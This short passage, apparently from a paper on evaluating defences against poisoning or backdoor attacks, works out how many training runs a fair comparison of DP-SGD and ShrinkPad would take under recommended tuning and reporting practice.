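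Abad and colleagues recommend giving each defence the same tuning effort, repeating every run, and reporting the spread of results and the running time. For DP-SGD, testing nine noise levels with five seeds on both a poisoned and a clean training set would take 90 training runs for one attack, before any tuning. The clean runs can be reused, so each further attack would add 45. ShrinkPad would need only ten ordinary training runs to test every shrink size against the first attack.
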